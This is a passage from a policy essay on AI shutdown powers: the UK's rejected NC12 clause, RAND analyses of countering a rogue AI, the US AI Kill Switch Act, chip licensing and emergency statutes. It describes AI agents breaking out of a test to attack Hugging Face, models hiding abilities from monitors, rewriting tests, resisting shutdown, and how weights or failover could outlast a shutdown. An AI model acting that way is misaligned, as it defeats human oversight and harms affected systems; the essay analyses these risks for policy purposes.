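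Both checks come after the government acts. The clause requires notice only of action that officials have already taken, although Computer Weekly describes operators getting as much notice as possible. The clause also doesn't expressly give a company the special route to the High Court to challenge the minister's original shutdown order, though the company could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review.

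The lack of an expiry date for shutdowns is a more serious gap. Parliament would debate the order but would not have to vote on it, and the data centre would stay closed until it had completed the required steps. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, an emergency change to the treaty's limits lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. A similar rule would make NC12 much harder to abuse without slowing the first response.

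### Why the British government refused

The Commons debated NC12 with many other amendments on 16 June 2026, and the bill went to the House of Lords the next day without it. Peers took up the idea in September. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a version from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The title comes from an objection that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology.

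Andy Burnham's government rejected the proposal on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026). A second objection, about systems built in the United States, appears in the headline *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

Both objections are correct about superintelligence. Closing every data centre in Britain would not stop a system running in Texas. The objections are weaker against NC12, which would give ministers a way to stop a particular system on British soil, not AI in general. If someone were using servers in Slough to attack British hospitals, ministers would still have reason to shut those servers down even if other dangerous servers existed abroad.

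By early September, the government's own amendments to the same bill included a related power to issue "vendor-related directions", which are orders to organisations about the suppliers they use. The power, as set out in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), does not mention AI, but the words "goods, services or facilities" are broad enough to cover an AI model.

| | NC12 | Vendor-related directions |
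|---|---|---|
| Who would have to act | Data-centre operators | Organisations on a list that ministers draw up, such as providers of essential services |
| What the minister must believe | A compromise involving AI exists and poses a catastrophic risk | Using a supplier's product creates, or could create, a risk to national security |
| What the order can do | Shut down data centres or AI systems | Ban, remove, disable or change the product |
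| Openness | Report to Parliament within seven days | The minister may require secrecy if national security needs it |

Without declaring an emergency, a minister could use the second power to make electricity companies and hospitals stop using an AI product. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and both Houses would normally have to approve the list of organisations first. Yet in some ways this power reaches further than the one the government refused, because the danger need only be possible and the public might never hear about the order. Tugba Basaran makes the same point about exceptional treatment under ordinary law at airports. The order would protect these organisations, but the AI would keep running for everyone else.

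On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. It was also considering changes to the bill to deal with "AI cyber and loss of control risks", including a way to report near misses. Two pilot projects had already used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in government software. None of this would let a minister switch anything off, and most of it is what Corry calls riskification, meaning lasting precaution against a danger.

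Later that month the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with penalties for refusal. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) explains that the clause could reach developers anywhere in the world if, for example, a British energy company used their models. Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine such a broad power, and that developers might respond by releasing models later in Britain or not at all. By then the bill had reached its last substantive stage for amendments, with the main debate due on 26 October.

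Sobel and ControlAI had made a securitizing move, with Sobel comparing the possible harm from superintelligent AI to a nuclear strike. The government, whose support the amendment needed, agreed that loss of control was worth preparing for but not that the danger called for a shutdown power. Within weeks it was asking for powers to inspect and test, which might catch a dangerous model before it ran in a data centre.

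### A whole country's AI data centres

NC12 refers to data centres in the plural, so a minister could in principle close many at once. That might make sense if copies of one system were attacking from several sites and nobody could tell which others it had reached. Closing many at once would require an up-to-date list of sites, staff at each who could verify the order, and a way to deal with sites that did not answer.

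The order would also need a timetable, because a power grid must keep supply and demand in balance. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same time. Demand on the grid fell by roughly 1,500 megawatts, and its operators had to cut generation quickly to control the voltage. A simultaneous national shutdown could cause a much larger drop. Closing the sites in stages would be safer for the grid but would give an AI system more time to move.

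Britain's computing is also concentrated in ways that make it difficult to shut down selectively. In the June debate, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel said that most British data centres are in Greater London. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, put Amazon and Microsoft's combined share of the public cloud market at 70% to 80% in the same debate. The tax authority and the National Health Service (NHS) have long contracts with such companies, and Onwurah complained that the government does not keep track of how much it depends on them. A minister would need to know which public services run in which buildings to predict what a shutdown would stop.

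Cyberattacks on single companies give some idea of the cost of lost computing. MPs heard an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the company and its suppliers between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. Nobody has a comparable figure for closing a country's AI data centres. An hour's closure might cost little more than a bad software failure, while a month's would disrupt every business that had handed work to AI.

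### Parts of the internet

If an AI system had spread across many countries, no single government could close all the data centres it was using. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice. The paper assumes an extreme case in which an AI outside human control is spreading around the world and poses an imminent threat to human welfare or the survival of the US government. The three options are a global internet shutdown, specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system, and an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons in space. Vermeer does not evaluate local measures such as cutting power to data centres, but considers them probably essential to any overall plan.

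A government might shut down the internet to stop the AI from copying itself and to keep its existing copies from working together. It could interfere with the system that directs traffic between networks, disrupt the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnect cables and exchanges.

Vermeer doubts that any of these would fully work. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks, with many alternative routes between them, and most of the owners are outside the United States. Losing the directory would stop most people from finding websites, but software that already has a numerical address could still connect to it. Governments have cut off their own populations for political reasons, but closing one country's few foreign connections is much easier than disconnecting the world.

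Even a successful shutdown would leave copies of the AI running wherever they had power. People would lose card payments, many phone calls and the systems hospitals use to share records. The engineers trying to remove the AI would lose the systems they use to coordinate and send out repairs. Briefly cutting selected links might be worthwhile if officials knew which ones the AI was using, but a long general shutdown could hurt the response more than the AI.

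Vermeer's second option is to release AI tools onto the networks to fight the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would be fairly simple programs that spread and compete with it for computing resources, while a "hunter/killer" AI would look for it and disable it. These tools could do less damage to everyone else than a shutdown. But they are speculative, they might fail against a more capable opponent, and people could lose control of them too.

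A cruder program showed the danger in August 2003, when someone released a computer worm, usually called Welchia, that looked for machines infected with a damaging worm called Blaster, deleted it and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Welchia did what its author apparently wanted on each computer, but its search for machines produced so much traffic that it clogged many networks, including the US Navy's.

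### Electronics over a wide area

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can create damaging voltages in wires and circuits far below. Some people have suggested using such a pulse to destroy the computers running a rogue AI. The United States has the weapons and could use them within hours without asking anyone.

Vermeer sets out four assumptions that would all have to hold: that the pulse would damage enough equipment, that enough suitable weapons were available, that the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people, and that other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons.

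The effect of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse on modern computers is very uncertain. In 1962 an American nuclear test over the Pacific put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, but electronics have changed greatly since then. Ordinary building materials weaken a pulse considerably, and Vermeer thinks the design of large data centres may protect them especially well. Power lines are more exposed, so an attack might black out the cities around the AI's computers and leave the computers intact. Data centres have backup generators and could keep running for a time after the water pumps had stopped.

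Whether the second assumption holds depends on the area to be covered. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of Iceland. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Fewer would be enough if the targets were all in a few places, but then a government could probably cut their power by gentler means.

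An electromagnetic pulse that damaged most computers could still be a disaster if the AI had backups or protected machines, because people would have lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it.

The fourth assumption is probably the least safe. Other governments would see American nuclear weapons exploding above their territory and their power grids failing. Without credible warning and prior agreement, this would look like the start of a nuclear war.

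A rough calculation shows how sure of the danger officials would need to be. Suppose, for illustration, that a pulse would remove 30% of the danger from the AI but had a 40% chance of provoking an equally bad nuclear war. If the chance of catastrophe was 50% without the attack, it would rise to 61% with it. If the chance was already 90%, the attack would reduce it to about 78%. The break-even point is about 69%, but it depends heavily on the assumed figures. If the pulse removed only 10% of the danger and had a 50% chance of provoking war, the break-even point would be about 91%. In both examples the attack makes sense only for officials who already think catastrophe is much more likely than not, and acting on a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

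Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on planning together and preventing that situation. The paper is preliminary and covers three options, so it does not prove that nothing could work. But it weakens the case for any plan that delays action on the assumption that someone can always shut down the whole system later.

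### Who is responsible for the attack?

Even a government that could shut down computing would have to decide whether to do so, often before it understood what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND put that problem to groups of officials and analysts. RAND ran the scenario, "Robot Insurgency", four times in 2025, in two-hour sessions. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council who had to advise the president.

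In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are still spreading and have begun to take over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

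The players' advice depended largely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, especially around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help immediately to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly ask for that help while sending forces to confront China, so a wrong guess in the first week might rule out the correct response a week later.

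Players in all four sessions also questioned whether the government could carry out a widespread shutdown. They wanted to know which systems were most dangerous, which infrastructure to unplug first and how to reach the companies that ran it. Some thought robots and other machines would need physical switches, since an attacker who controlled the software could ignore an electronic command. Players in two sessions worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

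They did find some actions that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. That supports the broad wording of NC12, which would let a minister close a data centre before anyone had established whether a person or an AI was behind an attack. It does not support the largest measures, because a nuclear pulse or a global internet shutdown would be disastrous if the attacker turned out to be a criminal gang.

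RAND's exercise is better evidence about confusion in an emergency than about what a government would do. About a third of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND also chose to emphasise loss of control, and it confirmed the cause of the crisis to the players after a week. In July 2026, Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI identified its own models, eight days after the break-in ended. A government might wait much longer for an answer if the attacker had something to hide or the developer feared prosecution.

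### What would still be running

A government can order computers in its own country to be shut down, but the work running on them can move abroad. Cloud companies design their services to restart elsewhere when a data centre fails, which is how many of Amazon's customers recovered from the Iranian attacks on its sites in the Gulf. This could defeat an emergency order. If officials cut power to a building in London, the company's software might treat this as an ordinary failure and restart the AI in Dublin or Frankfurt, even if neither the AI nor anyone at the company had planned it. To prevent this, the order would have to bind the company that runs the AI, wherever its servers are, as well as the building's operator. That would be fairly easy if the company cooperated and very difficult if it was foreign and did not.

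The AI's weights could also be copied elsewhere before the shutdown order arrived. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the servers that held the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than nine days. An engineer can set such a limit before any emergency, and it might do more to make a later shutdown useful than any power the government could claim.

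Sixteen H100 chips have enough memory to hold a stolen copy of a model that size, and MIRI's draft treaty would allow clusters of up to sixteen outside its monitored facilities. A single copy could therefore survive almost any shutdown of large data centres. It would have far less computing power, however, and could not run anything like the 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident. Reducing a dangerous system to a few hidden machines would not destroy it, but might give people time to protect their networks and look for those machines.

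The people most at risk from a shutdown may have nothing to do with AI. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted websites around the world and affected Lloyds Bank and the tax authority in Britain. Longer failures can be fatal. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

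An operator could avoid much of this harm by keeping large AI systems in separate buildings from payment systems and medical records. Some companies already build data centres only for AI, which a government could close with less damage. But separation becomes less useful as hospitals and banks start to depend on the AI models, because a doctor who relies on a model to read scans would lose it in a shutdown wherever it runs. The exercises NC12 proposed were meant to test whether an order would get through. They could also have shown which hospitals lost service as a result, and whether those hospitals could still treat patients.

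## What would a legally required off-switch do?

A shutdown order works only if someone has built the means to carry it out. NC12, the clause the British government rejected, would have required data-centre operators to build them. American proposals focus on the companies that develop and run AI, which know what each model is doing and who is using it. A law of this kind can require companies to be able to stop their systems, which matters most if they otherwise could not. It can also, or instead, give officials the power to order a stop, which matters most if companies are able to stop their systems but unwilling to.

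### California and Seoul

California nearly required an off-switch in August 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. According to Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every modified version still under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to set out in advance when it would use this ability, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

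Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. California's later law, SB 53, has no shutdown clause. Like New York's RAISE Act, it requires developers to report critical incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Perez points out that neither law lets anyone interrupt the model.

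The companies' own promises are weaker. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary and concerned whether to go ahead with a model. It gave nobody a way to stop one that was already running, though some news reports called it a kill switch.

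Several companies have since published detailed frameworks, and Perez finds the same gap in those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In its framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing any model that reaches the highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that level for cyberattacks. It paused internal uses that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it. That may have been sensible, but it also shows how much discretion a company has in interpreting its own promise.

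Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks and found seven with a binding requirement to stop something, three of which apply to an AI system in operation. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but only the people overseeing the system may use it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. Vietnamese authorities can have a system suspended after a serious incident. None of the three laws sets out how to coordinate a stop among several companies or when the system may restart.

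### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill contains both the duty and the power, and would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

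An AI system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed earlier, that comes to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 70 times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The limit in FLOP would rise as computing became cheaper, doubling if the price fell to $1 an hour.

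A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that contains one.
- It offers the system to others through an online service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition limits the bill to major developers, as TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* notes. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a company that spent billions of dollars on training and sold nothing would escape the law. The department could close this gap without going back to Congress, because it would have to revise both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

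Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. Presumably a shutdown includes ending the programs through which agents act.

The department would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, for use when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. A company might slow the system down, reduce its computing power, disable one of its abilities or suspend it before shutting it down. It might also move work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The bill's text only requires the department to consider this graduated framework, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, says the bill would "establish"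 it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a similar series of steps. Unlike the bill, it also recommends that developers build the controls outside the agent's own reasoning, so that stopping the agent does not depend on its cooperation. For example, cancelling the passwords an agent uses does not require it to obey, as telling it to stop does.

### What counts as an incident

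The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds, and incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws.

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
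3. The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples are a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor or off-switch, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

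This is almost exactly the usual definition of misalignment, and much broader than the ordinary meaning of loss of control. The text does not require any risk, although the Reuters report *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises the definition as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. Suppose a customer's coding agent rewrites tests so that its faulty program passes. It has pursued an unintended goal outside testing, so the definition, read literally, counts this as a loss-of-control scenario, even if the customer notices at once and nobody loses money.

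A court might read the general words narrowly because the examples are more serious. The Secretary's order must also be proportionate to the incident, so closing a whole service over some falsified tests would be hard to defend. But proportionality would be the main limit on the power, because the definition excludes so little. Drafters could solve this by requiring a credible risk of serious harm as well as an unintended goal.

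### One order, day by day

Suppose the Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, orders a company to shut down a model. The company must act "as soon as practicable". It must also preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users and operators about the order as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance by inspecting the site or examining the company's data.

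The company has until noon on Wednesday 3 March to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the company files at the deadline, the Secretary has until noon on Monday 8 March to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the company received even an internal decision, which would come from the same official who gave the order.

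The company also has until 30 April, 60 days after the order, to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, and the bill does not appear to require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first. Appeals courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a challenge, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. This is still better protection than NC12 expressly offered.

If the company defies the order, the department can fine it up to $20 million a day after a hearing, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. Sixty days of defiance would cost at most $1.2 billion. At that rate, a company that barely met the revenue condition would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days, but one earning $100 million a day from its model could pay the fine and still make money. For a rich company, the greater threat is a court order, which the department can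 ask the Attorney General to seek.

An order under the bill, like a shutdown under NC12, has no expiry date, and a 30-day limit would improve both. The bill does not specify what a company must show before restarting its model, and it sets no deadline for the Secretary's report to Congress.

### The July incident under the bill

Lieu's press release says the bill addresses the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in. Several of its provisions make that doubtful.

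OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered company because of its older products, but it is less clear whether the model would have been covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, which would leave out the unreleased research model behind most of the agents. If the revenue condition also applied to each model separately, it would exclude even GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in 2026 and so had earned nothing the year before. New models would then be exempt for months after their release.

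The bill's text supports a broader reading. It defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing, and uses sales to define a covered company. Once one successful product brought OpenAI under the law, its other expensive models would apparently be covered too, including unreleased ones. This reading fits the bill's purpose better, but Congress should not leave such an important point to litigation.

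The exclusion of testing is a bigger obstacle, because the agents were taking a test when they broke out. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article against the bill, says the exclusion covers the incidents that prompted the bill. The department could reply that an attack on another company's servers is outside the test, even if it began during one. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which helps that argument, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

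A good reason to exclude tests is that companies would have less incentive to look for dangerous behaviour if finding it risked a shutdown order. The law could protect honest testing and still cover July's events if the exclusion applied only while a test's effects stayed inside the controlled environment.

The requirement that an incident "has occurred" also limits early action. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that backs the bill, says in the press release that it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". That describes the steps companies might take themselves, but a government order would require an actual incident. Even a single case of a model hiding something from its monitor would be enough, but developers usually find such behaviour in tests, which do not count.

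Even if every definition had been met, an order would have had little to stop, because OpenAI shut down the research model on its own. The inspection after an order might have been the most useful part of the bill, since it could have caught the further version that OpenAI did not shut down until 29 July. The reporting duty would have added nothing, because companies get 15 days after learning of an incident and OpenAI announced this one within two or three.

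### Someone has to notice

OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in June or early July, but nobody there saw the need. Perez gives a much simpler example of the same failure. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

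After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a new rule for pausing its agents, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An AI monitor reads the agents' recorded reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have done more in July than the bill, which does not require companies to monitor their systems.

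Monitors also miss many attacks. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested one of its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each, it missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. That bill could cover some of what the off-switch bill leaves out.

Perez also has some evidence on whether the duty or the power is more urgent. He had two AI models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. In 632 of them, nobody stopped the system, but someone could have with the legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) that was missing. But among systems that act with little supervision, technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. This favours the duty to build an off-switch, but only weakly, because just six of those 30 cases involved software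 agents and most of the others involved vehicles and robots.

An AI system might also resist being stopped. Research since 2025 has found that some leading models sometimes resist shutdown, though clearer instructions often reduce or eliminate the resistance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this evidence far too thin to show that models would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. Perez found only two cases of resistance among the 1,213 incidents. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, which is very different from an AI system trying to preserve itself.

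### What could keep running

An agent consists of a model and a program that passes the model's instructions to other software. The model and the program often run on different companies' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent. The last column compares them with the bill's text.

| Where to stop the agent | What may continue | Does the AI Kill Switch Act name it? |
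|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already given | Yes |
| The agent's access to tools and services | Attempts to use another tool or route | Only through the optional step of disabling an ability |
| The server running the agent's program | The same program, restarted elsewhere | No |
| The servers running the model | The agent's program, with requests already sent | No, though stopping inference has much the same effect |
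| The chips | Copies on other chips | No |
| The power supply | Effects on systems elsewhere; the cut may also destroy records | No |

Stopping an agent at any of these points does not undo what it has already done. If it has sent a payment or deleted a customer's files, somebody has to reverse that separately. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't assign this job to anyone, but the Singapore recommendations assign it to whoever controls the environment in which the agent acts.

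The bill also omits training. A company that had switched off a misbehaving model could keep training its successor with the same flawed methods. The Secretary's order "may include" the four listed actions, which leaves the Secretary some room to demand others. But a company would have grounds to challenge an order to stop training, and the law would not have required it to prepare for one. SB 1047 was stronger here because its definition of a full shutdown included stopping the training run.

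The bill's largest gap is models that anyone can download. A developer can close its own service, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's computers. The bill applies to companies that offer a system through an online service, so it might not cover a developer that only published its model's weights, though it could cover a large cloud company that hosted the same model for paying customers. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu justifies the urgency by pointing to hacks by "closed-weight" models, which their developers keep to themselves. An off-switch can control those models, but the bill would do much less about a downloadable model that became equally capable a few months later.

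### The case for and against the switch

Writing in the online legal magazine Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off, and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act clearly gives the first power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, although one can doubt whether a political appointee should both give the order and hear the first appeal. The criticism is stronger on the other two points, because the Act does not define "shut down", and a "loss-of-control scenario" could be anything from falsified tests to an AI escaping with its own weights.

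The bill's supporters reply that control makes people more willing to use a technology. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, in the sponsors' press release. He expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. This argument is persuasive for the duty, since a bank will more readily let an agent move money if the supplier can stop it within seconds. It is less persuasive for the power, because drivers control their own brakes, whereas the power would let a government official stop a developer's agents.

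Foreign customers have particular reason to worry about that. CyberScoop questions whether any foreign government would want to run American agents with a remote off-switch, and warns that the bill would feed European fears of losing access to American technology. But the United States can already interrupt foreign access without this bill, as it showed in June 2026 when it used export law against two Anthropic models. A statute with defined triggers and a route to court might worry foreign customers less than improvised use of existing powers, but only if it replaced those powers, and this bill would leave them in place.

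Under the bill, the Secretary would order a shutdown and the company's own staff would carry it out, using controls that most online services already have. The government would get no access of its own to the company's systems. CyberScoop's main objection is that a mandatory off-switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will eventually find, but the danger is narrower than that. Someone who stole an administrator's password could use a fast, comprehensive off-switch to cut off every hospital and power company that relied on the model. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would reduce that danger, but would also delay the shutdown slightly.

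Congress has not acted on any of this. In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. Otherwise the bill expires and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

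### Switches inside the chips

A hardware off-switch could work in some cases where an order to a company would not, such as when a model has been stolen or downloaded. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would need an "operating license" to run. A protected part of the chip would check for a digitally signed licence, which a regulator or the manufacturer would renew periodically. Without a valid licence, the chip would stop or slow down. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar academic proposal from the same year, under which a chip might also disable itself if someone tampered with it.

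How quickly this could stop an AI would depend on how long each licence lasted. If a regulator stopped renewing licences at a random moment, a chip would keep running for half the licence period on average. With weekly licences, that is three and a half days, longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted. Hourly licences would cut the average to 30 minutes, but then an hour's failure of the licensing service would stop every licensed chip, including those hospitals were using. A direct shutdown command would avoid the wait, but it would need a permanent connection to the chip, which an attacker could also try to use.

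The regulator would have to know which chips were running the dangerous system, and those chips would need an off-switch. Millions of chips already in use do not have one. Some versions of the technology exist, but Axios reports that they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate so that all advanced chips included the technology. Otherwise, an AI developer planning to evade the rules would buy older or foreign chips.

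The backdoor objection is much stronger here, because an outside body really would hold the key. Even the academics who made the 2024 proposal warned that criminals might attack a badly designed switch, according to Slashdot. CyberScoop cites the Clipper Chip as a precedent, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The article wrongly says that the flaw let unauthorised people exploit the government's access. The precedent is still relevant, but it points to a different danger. Someone might trick a licensed chip into running without permission, so that the switch worked against everyone except the people it was meant to stop.

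An attack on the licensing system would do the most damage. An attacker who controlled the system could stop AI chips across whole countries at once, which a hostile state might find more useful than bombing data centres. Designers could split the signing key among several organisations, so that a single break-in would not be enough to revoke licences. They could also let chips run for some days after losing contact with the regulator. This would give hospitals that use the chips more time, but it would give the same extra time to a rogue system running on the same kind of chip.

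## Can emergency law be used to license or block AI models?

The United States has no federal law in force specifically for shutting down AI models. A president who wanted to stop one today would have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote with steel, foreign bank accounts and weapons parts in mind. The Trump administration used one of these statutes in June 2026, and two of the world's most capable models went offline everywhere within hours. The statute requires no declared emergency, but the order took effect before any hearing or court review.

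### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct private industry towards national defence. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains how its powers apply to AI in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

The mildest power in the Defense Production Act, in Title VII, lets the government collect information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to make companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The order let officials see what companies were building but gave them no way to stop it. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

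Title I is much more forceful. It lets the government require a company to fill government orders before others, which is routine in defence purchasing, and to accept contracts. The government can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defence. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but they have rarely used it since, and courts have hardly tested it.

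These powers exist to get things made and delivered, so they are better suited to expanding AI than to restricting it. A president might try to halt a training run by assigning its chips to the military. But the president would have to claim that national defence needed those particular chips, and the developer could resume the run on others. An order forbidding the training outright would require a very broad reading of a law about distributing scarce goods.

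The one public threat to use Title I against an AI company was an attempt to loosen restrictions. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Anthropic would not allow its models to run autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have had a respectable case for demanding the existing model without those contractual limits, but a weaker one for making Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This is because a retrained model looks like a new product, and federal rules normally let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply.

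This episode should worry anyone who hopes to use the Act against misaligned AI, because a president who wanted safeguards removed could use the same broad wording. Anthropic held to its terms despite the threat, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in early March.

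The Act was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress extended it. It is evidently still in use, since the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million under it on 8 October.

### Declared emergencies and foreign property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 comes closer to a power to block AI models. The Supreme Court explained how it works in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the country and declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Congress can end the emergency against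 the president's wishes only with enough votes to override a veto.

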